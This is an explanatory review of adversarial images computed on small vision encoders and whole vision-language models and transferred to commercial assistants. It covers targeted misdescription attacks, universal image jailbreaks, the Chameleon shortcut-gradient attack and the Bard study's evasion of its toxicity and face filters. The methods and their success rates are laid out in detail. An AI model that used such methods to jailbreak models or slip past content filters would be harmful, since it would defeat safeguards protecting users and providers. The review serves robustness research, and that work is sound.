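# Adversarial images built on small vision encoders and used against large multimodal models

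## How multimodal models read images, and how an attack is carried from one model to another

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong output, while a person sees little or nothing unusual. An attacker can compute the image on one network and use it against another, and if it works there, researchers say the attack transfers. The evidence on transfer is mixed for multimodal assistants, the commercial chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make open models comply with harmful requests. The images almost never worked on other open models, including some that shared parts with the models attacked. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025)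 altered images using a few public CLIP encoders, small networks that turn a picture into numbers and write no text. They reported that more than 90 per cent of these images made GPT-4o, a much larger system that outsiders cannot inspect, describe something the picture did not show.

### From pixels to words

Most open vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text, have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a projector converts those vectors into the form that the language model takes as input, and the language model writes the answer.

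In a colour image 224 pixels on a side, each pixel has three values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The encoder, usually a vision transformer (ViT), first cuts the image into equal squares called patches. This gives 49 patches if each is 32 pixels wide, or 196 if each is 16 pixels wide. *MobileVLM* (2023) describes the next steps in the CLIP encoder it uses. A linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a vector, the encoder adds numbers that mark the patch's position in the image, and the whole sequence goes through a transformer, the type of network that language models also use. The transformer updates each patch's vector with information from the others, so a patch of brown fur gets a different vector in a picture of a dog than in a picture of a coat. The sequence often includes an extra vector that summarises the whole image, but many VLMs don't use this summary and give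 their language model the individual patch vectors instead.

In the models that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked, the projector is a short stack of layers (a multi-layer perceptron). Its output vectors have the same width as the vectors the language model uses for words, so the language model can process the picture and the user's question as one sequence. Developers commonly train the projector first and then the projector and language model together, though some use a single stage. The vision encoder may not change during training. *MobileCLIP2* (2025), a paper on compact encoders, keeps it frozen in the VLMs it builds for testing. An open VLM can therefore contain an exact copy of an encoder that anybody can download.

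Not every multimodal model has such an encoder. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes late-fusion models, which process image and text separately before combining them, from early-fusion models, in which one transformer takes in both from the start. An early-fusion model converts image patches with only a linear layer, then handles image and text as one stream of tokens, the units a transformer processes. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from scratch and found the two designs about equally good for the same computing budget, with a slight edge for early fusion when the budget was small. An early-fusion model has no separate vision encoder that could resemble the attacker's, so if an image computed on CLIP fools it, a shared component cannot be the reason.

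### CLIP and the comparison of embeddings

CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training) has an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Each encoder ends in a linear map to vectors with the same number of entries, so images and texts become points in one space. The vector for a whole image or text is its embedding.

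Training compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which for two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out the lengths of the vectors. What remains depends only on direction: 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. At each training step CLIP takes N = 32,768 pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text. That makes about 1.07 billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. For image i, with embedding aᵢ, and the texts with embeddings bⱼ, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

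−log [ exp(s·cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s·cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)) ].

Here s is a scaling factor, learned during training and capped at 100. The loss is low when an image scores far higher with its own text than with the other 32,767 texts. A second term compares each text with the images in the same way, and CLIP averages the two terms.

Cosine similarity is a sensible way to compare CLIP embeddings because training used it to arrange them. The loss compares images only with captions, but two photographs of dogs have to match much the same captions, so training pushes their embeddings towards the same region.

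The raw scores can mislead, because the difference between them is what counts. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured scores on the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32 for randomly chosen captions. Images generated from a caption scored 0.313 with it on average, and unrelated photographs scored 0.142. Both are low on a scale that runs to 1, but a scaling factor of 100 turns the gap of 0.171 into 17.1 in the exponent, which makes one term in the loss more than 20 million times the other.

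Radford and colleagues varied the training images only by taking a random square crop of each, so training did not teach the encoder to withstand deliberate changes to pixel values.

### How small the small encoders are

An encoder's name gives its size class and patch size. ViT-B/32 is a "base" vision transformer with 32-pixel patches, and ViT-L/14 is a "large" one with 14-pixel patches. The table lists the number of parameters (the learned numbers inside a network) separately for the image and text encoders, which are often called towers. The figures in the first three rows come from *MobileCLIP2*, and the rest come from *EVA-CLIP-18B* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

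| Model | Image tower | Text tower |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 86 million | 63 million |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 63 million |
| ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 124 million |
| OpenCLIP-G/14 | 1.8 billion | 695 million |
| EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+ | 4.4 billion | 695 million |
| InternVL-C | 6.0 billion | 8.0 billion |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 17.5 billion | 695 million |

The two base encoders, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, are nearly the same network. A 32-pixel patch holds 3,072 colour values, four times as many as a 16-pixel patch, so ViT-B/32 needs a larger linear input layer, and some sources give it a slightly higher parameter count. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) lists a version fitted with a classifier at 88.2 million. Patch size affects transfer in ways that have little to do with these two million extra parameters. EVA-CLIP-18B, which Sun and colleagues presented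 as the largest open CLIP model of its time, has an image encoder about two hundred times the size of either.

Vision encoders are also much smaller than the language models they are paired with. Some of the VLMs that Schaeffer and colleagues used in their experiments join ViT-L/14 to Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters, roughly 23 times as many as the encoder has. Sun and colleagues noted in 2024 that language models had reached 100 billion parameters or more, while vision encoders were still far smaller.

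No such comparison is possible for the commercial assistants, because their makers do not disclose the models' sizes or which vision encoder, if any, they use. Li and colleagues list architecture, training data and fine-tuning among the things an attacker does not know. GPT-4o is very likely far larger than an 86-million-parameter encoder, but the size of its image-reading part, and whether that part resembles CLIP, are not publicly known.

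### Changing the image

To keep the change inconspicuous, attackers work within a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any single colour value may move. For an original image x and an altered image x′ the rule is

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where the left side stands for the largest difference at any one value. Zhao and colleagues allowed 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. A budget of 16, about 6 per cent of the scale, has since become common, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, adopt it for their comparison of more than a hundred transfer attacks. The budget caps the size of each change and puts no cap on their number. Every value in the image may move.

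The attacker then has to decide which way to move each one. Anyone who holds a network's parameters can compute the gradient, which gives, for every colour value, how fast some chosen objective J rises as that value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the sign of the gradient and moving every value by the full budget in that direction. Later attacks mostly take many smaller steps of size α:

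xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)) ).

After each step, clipping moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. It also keeps every value between 0 and 255 so that the result is a valid image, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. Wang and colleagues use a step size of 1.6 and an ε of 16, taking 10 steps to cause any error and 300 to cause a particular one. They also warn that several studies tested images with fractional colour values, which ordinary image files do not store, and advise saving the image as a PNG or JPG before testing it.

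Goodfellow and colleagues explained with simple arithmetic why such small changes can do so much. Suppose a network scored an image by multiplying each colour value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding up the products. A 224 by 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Let the weights average 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. Now raise every value with a positive weight by 16/255 and lower every value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the score by only about 0.00006, but all of them push the same way, and the total is

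150,528 × 0.001 × 16/255 ≈ 9.4.

If a standard logistic function converts the score into a probability, a shift of 9.4 is enough to raise that probability from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because the contributions of individual pixels mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, noise typically shifts the score by about 0.024, nearly 400 times less. Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the effect on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent, though the pixel changes were far larger, at a quarter of the full scale.

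Real encoders are not linear, so the arithmetic is only approximate. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and found that networks were less linear along the signed-gradient direction than along random ones. This is a good reason to take many small steps, since the gradient soon becomes inaccurate as the image changes. But an image has so many values that tiny, coordinated changes to them can still add up to a large effect.

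### Carrying the image to another model

An attacker cannot compute the gradient of a commercial assistant because they don't have the model's parameters. Instead, they compute the altered image on a surrogate, an open model that they can fully access, and then give the image to the victim model, whose internals are hidden.

The linear example also shows what transfer requires. Suppose the victim model is a second linear score, with weights of the same uniform size but its own pattern of signs. If its signs match the surrogate's at half of the 150,528 positions, as expected by chance, the pushes cancel and the score does not move. If they match at 60 per cent, the score moves by 1.9, and if they all match, it moves by 9.4. Transfer therefore depends on how similarly the two models respond to pixels, and modest agreement can be enough if the victim's decision is close.

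It also follows that an image can be fitted too closely to its surrogate. Wang and colleagues altered images on ResNet-50, a convolutional network (an older design than the vision transformer). A single signed step with the full budget made ResNet-50 err on 49.2 per cent of the images and VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 54.6 per cent. Ten smaller steps raised the error rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6 per cent but lowered it to 36.5 per cent on VGG-16 and from 11.9 to 7.5 per cent on a vision transformer, because the extra optimisation exploited peculiarities of ResNet-50. Much of the later work on transfer tries to prevent this, for instance by computing the image on several surrogates at once or by cropping it at random between steps.

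How much has to carry over depends on what the attacker wants. The least demanding aim is any error: the victim model may say anything as long as it is wrong. In a targeted misdescription the attacker picks a source image, which is the one to alter, and a target image, whose content the victim model should report instead, so that a photograph of a dog comes back as a description of a bus. On a vision encoder f the objective is to maximise

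cos( f(x′), f(target) )

within the budget, and no language model takes part. The gap in difficulty between these two aims can be very wide. Wang and colleagues computed images on four convolutional networks together and tried them on Swin, a classifier built on transformers. With a plain averaging method 65.3 per cent of the images made Swin err, and 0.9 per cent made it give the label chosen in advance. That is no fixed limit, since a method called L2T, which transforms the image before each gradient calculation, reached 84.3 per cent on the same targeted test from ResNet-50 alone.

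An image jailbreak is an image optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. It is universal if the same image works for many requests. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised such images to raise the probability that a VLM gives a set of harmful responses to a matching set of requests. Because this objective depends on the model's text output, the surrogate has to be a whole VLM, and the gradient runs from that output back through the language model and the projector to the pixels. To work on a new victim model, the image must make the language model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, whereas an attack that causes a misdescription only has to change what the image appears to contain.

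A success rate for one of these aims is weak evidence of the success rate for another. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) sought jailbreaks, using images computed on whole VLMs, while Li and colleagues (2025) sought misdescriptions, using images computed on encoders alone. Either the aim or the type of model used could explain the gap between their results, and we can find out which does only through experiments that vary one and hold the other fixed.

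## The first attacks built on CLIP, 2023

Later attacks are usually compared with two studies from 2023. Zhao and colleagues used CLIP to make open VLMs describe something the researchers had picked in advance. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, attacked commercial assistants and counted any wrong description of the main object as a success. Both attacks worked on at least some of the models they targeted, but the same methods almost always failed when Li and colleagues tried them on the commercial models of 2025.

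### AttackVLM

Zhao and colleagues designed their method, AttackVLM, for an attacker who sees only the victim model's answers, cannot change the user's question and has a perturbation budget of 8. They took their source images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and for each one picked a target text at random from the captions of another collection, MS-COCO.

They tried two objectives on the surrogate. Text matching compares the altered image x′ directly with the target text t and maximises

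f(x′)·g(t),

where f is the image encoder and g the text encoder. Image matching first has a text-to-image generator h, such as Stable Diffusion, draw a picture of t, and then maximises

f(x′)·f(h(t)).

The attacker needs only the generator's output image, not its gradients, so a commercial image generation service would also work. With 100 small steps on ViT-B/32, optimizing either objective takes about 0.6 seconds per image.

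Text matching looks much stronger on the surrogate itself, ViT-B/32. There, image matching brought the altered photographs' average score with the target caption to 0.302, close to the 0.313 of pictures generated from the caption, while text matching brought it to 0.570. Image matching did better on the victim models, a result that Zhao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The scores fit that explanation, because 0.570 is far above the score of a proper picture of the caption, so text matching has probably exploited something peculiar to how this encoder relates pixels to words. Image matching targets the embedding of an actual picture, and other encoders are more likely to have a counterpart for that. Zhao and colleagues also had a prior reason to doubt text matching, since earlier research suggested that VLMs may treat a caption as a bag of words, which would make image-text similarity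 an unreliable objective.

Zhao and colleagues attacked six open models. BLIP and BLIP-2 write captions, UniDiffuser converts images to text and text to images, and Img2Prompt turns an image into prompts for a separate language model. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are chat models that use the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. Zhao and colleagues used CLIP text encoders to measure how closely each model's answer resembled the target text. The table gives averages over five such encoders.

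| Victim model | Parameters | Unaltered image | Text matching | Image matching | Image matching plus queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 224 million | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 1.4 billion | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 1.7 billion | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 3.7 billion | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 13.3 billion | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
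| MiniGPT-4 | 14.1 billion | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

(The paper prints identical text-matching scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 on all five encoders, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.)

Even an unrelated answer scores about 0.4, so gains should be measured from the scores for unaltered images. By that measure, image matching raised the score by about 0.30 on BLIP and UniDiffuser and about 0.10 on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. On Img2Prompt and LLaVA the gain was less than 0.02, so transfer alone had almost no effect on them. The size of the victim model doesn't explain these differences, since the score rose seven times as much on MiniGPT-4, the largest of the six, as on Img2Prompt.

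The last column adds a step that goes beyond transfer. Starting from the image-matching result, the attacker sends the victim model slightly different versions of the image and compares the answers. Let S(x′) be the similarity between the victim's answer and the target text, according to a text encoder. The attacker draws N random directions δₙ, tries a small step of size σ along each, and estimates the gradient as

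∇S(x′) ≈ (1/Nσ) Σₙ [ S(x′ + σδₙ) − S(x′) ] δₙ.

Directions that bring the answer closer to the target text get a positive weight and those that take it further away get a negative one, so the sum points roughly in the direction that increases similarity to the target. With N = 100 and eight steps, this takes around 800 queries per image. The method helped most on Img2Prompt, where transfer had failed, and produced the only real gain on LLaVA. The scores overstate the improvement a little, because the queries optimise nearly the same quantity that the evaluation measures. Zhao and colleagues also split a fixed perturbation budget of 8 between transfer and queries on UniDiffuser, which worked better than using either alone.

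A reader can't tell from a similarity of 0.52 whether the attack worked. Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024) made this complaint in *Chain of Attack* and had a language model judge whether each answer matched the target text, with half marks for answers that were wrong but didn't match it. They computed the images on ViT-B/16, again with a budget of 8 and without queries. By this measure, image matching scored 90 per cent on UniDiffuser, 47 per cent on a small captioning model, SmallCap, and 2.6 and 3.6 per cent on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. AttackVLM therefore transferred poorly to open chat models even before anyone tried it on GPT-4o.

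### The attack on Bard

Dong and colleagues tested Bard in September 2023 with 100 images and a budget of 16. Their main attack has no target. It simply pushes the image's embedding away from where it started, by maximising

Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)‖²

over three image encoders: a plain ViT-B/16, one from CLIP and one from BLIP-2.

To keep the image from fitting these three too closely, they combined two earlier techniques into a method called SSA-CWA. The spectrum simulation attack (SSA) splits the image into frequencies, from broad shading to fine texture. It changes their strengths at random before computing each gradient, which is a little like having many slightly different surrogates.

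The common weakness attack (CWA) comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. Write Lᵢ for the attacker's loss on model i, which is low when the attack works, and let pᵢ be the nearest image at which that loss reaches a minimum. Close to pᵢ,

Lᵢ(x′) ≈ Lᵢ(pᵢ) + ½ (x′ − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x′ − pᵢ),

where the matrix Hᵢ (the Hessian) gives the curvature of the loss in every direction. The attacker can search for minima only on the surrogates, and the victim model's minimum will lie some way off. In one dimension, with curvature h and distance d, that miss costs ½hd². Halving the curvature halves the cost, and halving the distance cuts it to a quarter. A good adversarial image should therefore sit in a flat region and close to the minima of all the surrogates at once.

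To find flat regions, CWA first takes a step that increases the loss and computes the downhill step from there, which tends to steer the image out of narrow dips. To get close to each surrogate's minimum, it takes a small step on each one in turn and then moves in the combined direction. Chen and colleagues show that this favours changes on which the surrogates' gradients agree.

Bard misidentified the main object in 22 per cent of the altered images and refused to describe another 5 per cent. With the unaltered images it made no such errors and refused 1 per cent. Dong and colleagues did not count mistakes about colour, number or background. In one successful attack, Bard took a panda's face for a painting of a woman's face, though the attack did not target that answer. A smaller test on 20 images compared sets of surrogate encoders. Images built on a single encoder fooled Bard at most once,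 those built on a pair fooled it two or three times, and those built on all three fooled it four times. These numbers are small, but later studies confirmed that combining encoders helps.

Dong and colleagues also tried whole VLMs as surrogates. They optimised the image so that BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 would produce a chosen sentence, and this fooled Bard only 10 per cent of the time. They suggested that an attack through the language model transfers less well because language models differ from one another more than vision encoders do. That may be right, but the comparison is confounded because the whole-model attack had to produce a particular sentence, while the encoder attack could move the image's embedding in any direction.

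Dong and colleagues then gave the images from the encoder attack to other assistants. Baidu's ERNIE Bot got 86 per cent of them wrong, and GPT-4V, which OpenAI released while the study was under way, got 45 per cent wrong. Microsoft's Bing Chat misdescribed 26 per cent and refused 30 per cent because of the noise in them. Of the images it did not refuse, it got 37 per cent wrong. They attribute GPT-4V's higher rate to its giving vague descriptions where Bing Chat would refuse. Some of GPT-4V's errors therefore seem to be answers that missed the object without naming a different one.

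Bard also had filters that rejected pictures of faces and of violent or pornographic scenes. Some open toxicity detectors are simple classifiers on top of CLIP, so Dong and colleagues ran the same embedding attack against Bard's toxicity filter, and 36 of 100 attacked images got past it. The face filter was harder to evade. Using three open face detectors as surrogates and a budget of 16, they got 4 per cent of high-resolution portraits and 8 per cent of low-resolution ones through. Doubling the budget raised these figures to 7 and 38 per cent.

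### What happened on later models

In 2025 Li and colleagues ran both methods as targeted attacks on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, with a budget of 16. They counted an attack as successful when the model's description of the altered image was similar enough to its description of the target image. AttackVLM scored between 0 and 2 per cent with each of three CLIP encoders as its surrogate. SSA-CWA scored 9 per cent on GPT-4o, 4 per cent on Gemini and 5 per cent on Claude. Raising the budget from 4 to 16 left AttackVLM's rate on GPT-4o at 2 per cent.

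The drop from Bard's 22 per cent does not measure how much assistants had improved, because Dong and colleagues accepted any wrong object, while Li and colleagues required a particular one. SSA-CWA could also still be effective. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), whose team overlaps with the Bard study's, ran it with target images and 12 CLIP encoders. With a budget of 16, GPT-4o mentioned the target in 52 per cent of cases when it was a car and 99 per cent when it was a cat. Claude 3.5's rates ranged from 42 to 91 per cent. This test was easier than Li and colleagues', since it used only five everyday targets and counted any mention in the description as a success. The larger set of surrogates probably helped too, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap it explains. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients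 of many surrogates increasingly cancel out under plain averaging, and that CWA avoids this.

To find out why the attacks failed, Li and colleagues examined the altered images and the models' replies. In the failed images, the changes to the pixels were spread almost evenly over the permitted range, like uniform random noise, with no emphasis on any part of the picture. When magnified, AttackVLM's changes showed almost no recognisable content, and SSA-CWA's showed rough shapes without detail. Li and colleagues report that around 20 per cent of the replies used vague terms such as "blurry" or "abstract". The share varied widely between models. For AttackVLM it was 6 per cent on GPT-4o and 45 per cent on Gemini, and for SSA-CWA it was 21 and 75 per cent. They conclude that the models often detect that something is wrong with the image but can't identify what it is meant to show. Such a reply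 may count as a success in an untargeted test, as seems to have happened with GPT-4V, but it is a failure in a targeted test.

The even spread of values is weak evidence on its own because it doesn't show where in the image the changes are. Shuffling the pixels of a clear pattern would leave the distribution unchanged. The magnified images are more persuasive, because the method that produced rough shapes did somewhat better than the one that produced none, and Li and colleagues' own attack, which crops the image at random during optimisation, produced clearer detail and reached 95 per cent on GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues also found that the target became easier to recognise in the changes as they added surrogates.

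Still, recognisable content can't be a general requirement for transfer. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues magnified their perturbations tenfold and found no trace of the target, and a captioning model detected none either. But the images had succeeded against an open VLM, and Zhao and colleagues took the missing content as a sign that such models are inherently vulnerable.

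## The 2024 search for jailbreak images that transfer

The attacks described so far change what a model reports seeing. In June 2023 two groups found that an image can also make a model say things it would normally refuse to, if the attacker can compute gradients through the whole model. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, computed gradients from the text output of three open VLMs back to the pixels and made all three produce chosen toxic phrases in every trial. The best text attack they tried on Vicuna, the language model inside two of the three, worked 8 per cent of the time. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, optimised one image on 66 insulting sentences. With a budget of 16, the image raised MiniGPT-4's compliance with requests about violence and crime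 from 50 to 80 per cent, although the sentences contained no instructions for crimes.

An attacker who cannot see inside the victim model also needs the image to transfer from another model. Carlini and colleagues did not test this, and Qi and colleagues tested it in a limited way. They gave each model 1,225 sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations and used a classifier to count how many of the continuations were toxic. An image computed on MiniGPT-4 raised the toxic share from 34 to 58 per cent on InstructBLIP and from 9 to 18 per cent on LLaVA. These figures slightly overstate the attack's success, because Qi and colleagues reported the best of four images for each pair of models. The largest gains were between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which use the same language model and the same type of vision encoder. Toxic continuations also do not show that a model would help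 someone do harm.

Schaeffer and colleagues had good reason to expect that full jailbreaks would transfer too. Altered images were known to transfer between image classifiers. A text attack called GCG had used open language models to find strings of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, also got GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard to comply. The researchers looked for the image equivalent and tested more than 40 open VLMs.

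### The models, the loss and the judge

Most of these models came from Prismatic, a suite that Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues built to find out which design choices make a VLM better (*Prismatic VLMs*, 2024). They started from a copy of LLaVA-1.5, which joins CLIP ViT-L/14 to Vicuna, and changed one thing at a time, such as the vision encoder, the language model or the training data. They also fixed the random starting values and the order of the training examples. Two Prismatic models can therefore differ in a single known respect, so if an image fails to transfer between them, that difference is the likely cause. The vision encoder normally stays frozen while the rest of the model trains, because Karamcheti and colleagues found that updating it made the results much worse.

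Schaeffer and colleagues added 18 models of their own, pairing six language models with three choices of encoder: CLIP, SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learns from captioned images), and SigLIP combined with DINOv2 (which learns from images alone). They also used Qwen-VL and DeepSeek-VL from outside the suite. The language models ranged from 2 to 13 billion parameters.

To compute a jailbreak image x, they minimised

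L(x) = − Σₙ Σₘ log pₘ( rₙ | qₙ, x ).

Here qₙ is a harmful request, rₙ is a harmful response prepared in advance, and pₘ is the probability that model m gives this response to the request and the image. The inner sum runs over the attacked models and the outer sum over the requests, so one image has to work for every model and every request. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so doubling the probability of every token in a 50-token response makes the whole response about a million billion times as likely.

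Schaeffer and colleagues optimised each 512-by-512-pixel image for 50,000 steps. They describe no perturbation budget. Leaving the changes unlimited gave the attack its best chance, and a user who wants to jailbreak an assistant has no need to hide them. Whether an image started as random noise or a photograph made no difference.

The researchers used three sets of requests and responses. AdvBench, from the GCG work, has 416 pairs for optimising the images and 104 for testing, and its responses all begin with "Sure" and then restate the request. The researchers made the second set, which is the same size, by hand-editing material from an Anthropic collection of people's attempts to provoke a model. For the third, they had language models write about 60,000 pairs on 51 harmful topics and kept 12,000 of them for testing.

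The loss alone is an imperfect measure of success, because a model may comply in different words from the prepared response. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore had Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model from Anthropic, rate replies from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful, and useful to somebody with harmful aims), and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They also tried two open classifiers but dropped them because they disagreed too often with the researchers' judgement. The percentages in their results are average rescaled ratings, not the share of attacks that succeeded. A score of 87.5 per cent corresponds to an average rating of 4.5, and 15 per cent to a rating of 1.6.

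This criterion is stricter than some earlier ones. Niu and colleagues had reported jailbreak images that transferred, but according to Schaeffer and colleagues, Niu's team counted any reply as a success, even nonsense, unless it opened with a stock refusal.

### One surrogate, then eight

Schaeffer and colleagues computed jailbreak images on 30 different surrogate models. Every image worked on the model it was computed on, and computing it took fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. The same images had little or no effect on other models, whichever set of requests the researchers used and whichever components the surrogate and the other model shared.

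Schaeffer and colleagues then optimised one image on each of three groups of eight VLMs. Optimising on several models at once had helped Dong and colleagues against Bard. Here, each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, including on requests not used in the optimisation, but failed on every model outside the group.

Optimizing the image against all eight models together took about as many steps as optimizing it against one, and the loss ended up equally low. This is surprising because extra surrogates are supposed to help by making the problem harder, so that the image has to exploit something the models share rather than the quirks of one. If adding seven models didn't make the problem noticeably harder, the image probably had room to exploit each model's quirks separately.

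Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images give the optimisation too much freedom. The GCG attack chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of at most 160,000, so the number of possible strings has about 105 digits. Their images have 786,432 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. With so many candidates, some will jailbreak any given set of eight models without affecting a ninth. The researchers expect that reliable transfer may require better constraints on the optimisation, since adding surrogates is unlikely to constrain it enough.

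The size of the space can't be the whole explanation, though. A 224 by 224 image with a budget of 16 still allows a number of variants roughly 230,000 digits long, yet attacks on vision encoders in that space do benefit from extra surrogates. The attacker's goal, or the networks the gradient passes through, must also matter.

### Models that differ in one respect

After finding no transfer between different models, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for it between nearly identical ones. They started with a Prismatic model that combined CLIP ViT-L/14 with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and was trained for one pass through the LLaVA-1.5 instruction data. They compared it with eight very similar models.

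Three of these models started from the same components as the original model, including the projector's random initial values, but were also trained on one or two further datasets. An image computed on the original raised their scores from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the original. The image partly transferred, but even this small difference in training made it considerably less effective.

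Another four were later checkpoints of the original model, saved after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 passes through the same data. The image became less effective as training continued. After three passes, the model scored about 40 per cent with the image and about 30 per cent without it. Schaeffer and colleagues mention that the scores of many of their models vary by around 10 points through random sampling alone, so this difference may be noise. If the same holds for commercial models, a routine update could disable a jailbreak image even if the attacker had obtained the previous version.

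The remaining related model differed in its training procedure. Its projector was first trained alone on 558,000 captioned images, then together with the language model on 665,000 examples, most of them instructions about images. The original model had skipped the first stage, which Karamcheti and colleagues had found could be omitted without harming performance, reducing computation by 20 to 25 per cent. However, an image computed on the one-stage model did not transfer to the two-stage model at all, so two models can evidently be about equally good at ordinary tasks and still not share this weakness.

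In the last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues set aside each of the nine models in turn as the victim and computed images on one, two or all eight of the others. This time, transfer improved as they added surrogates. With eight, the scores came close to the maximum for every victim except the two-stage model, on which the image still had no effect.

| How the victim differs from the original model | Score without attack | Image from the original model alone | Image from the eight other models |
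|---|---|---|---|
| Further training data | about 15% | 40–60% | near the maximum |
| Three passes through the data | about 30% | about 40% | near the maximum |
| Two-stage training | – | no transfer | no transfer |

This is the strongest transfer in the study, but it required surrogates very similar to the victim. When the victim was the checkpoint after two passes, for example, the surrogates included checkpoints from before and after it, at 1.5 and 3 passes. Schaeffer and colleagues call such models "highly similar" and say that they have no mathematical definition of the term. Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial assistant has eight near-copies of it. The finding is more relevant to products made by lightly retraining an open VLM, because an attacker could download the original and train variants of it.

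### Why a shared vision encoder did not help

The most important result for attacks built on CLIP is that jailbreak images did not transfer even between models with the same vision encoder. Two Prismatic models with the same frozen encoder and the same input size convert an image into exactly the same patch vectors. If a jailbreak image works on only one of them, the cause must be in the projector or the language model.

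The comparison of one-stage and two-stage training narrows this down, because both models have the same encoder and began with the same language model. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the first stage leaves the language model untouched, so it only changes the projector's starting point for the second. They conclude that the way the encoder's output enters the language model is critical for transfer. The evidence fits this conclusion but comes from only one pair of models, attacked in one direction. Each language model is also trained together with its projector, so the two language models differ by the end of training, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the projectors.

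A shared encoder doesn't help these jailbreak images transfer, even though attacks on encoders are the ones that reach commercial assistants. A plausible explanation, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not test, is that the two kinds of attack rely on different things. Any VLM that can describe photographs has learned to interpret the vectors its encoder produces for a bus, so an attacker who makes a picture of a dog produce similar vectors can expect every model with that encoder to describe a bus. A jailbreak image doesn't have to resemble anything, and optimisation can lead to vectors that no ordinary picture would produce. Training gives two models no reason to treat those vectors alike, which would explain why the jailbreak images depended so heavily on the projector.

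Images did not transfer between models that shared a language model either, although jailbreaks are meant to act on the language model. The Prismatic models had no safety training of their own, and building a VLM tends to weaken any safety training its language model had. This is probably why several of them scored 15 to 30 per cent without any attack. The negative result is more convincing because the transferred images failed against models that were already fairly willing to comply.

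### Early-fusion models

The problem may be having a projector at all. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, which has no projector and was then the only open family of early-fusion models. Unlike the models of Shukor and colleagues, Chameleon uses a separately trained network to convert the image into 1,024 vectors, then replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed list. The transformer receives these entries as tokens, as it does words.

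The replacement step blocks the usual attack because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the chosen entries the same, which makes the gradient zero, and occasionally makes one jump to a different entry. Rando and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to imitate the step smoothly, and computed their gradients through this "shortcut" instead. They built an embedding shortcut, which produces the vectors that the transformer would have received, and a one-hot shortcut, which produces a probability for each entry on the list.

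The test used 80 harmful requests. Without an attack, Chameleon-7B, the version with 7 billion parameters, gave unsafe answers to 2.5 per cent of them. A single image optimised on ten other requests raised the rate to 72.5 per cent when made with the embedding shortcut and 53.8 per cent when made with the one-hot shortcut.

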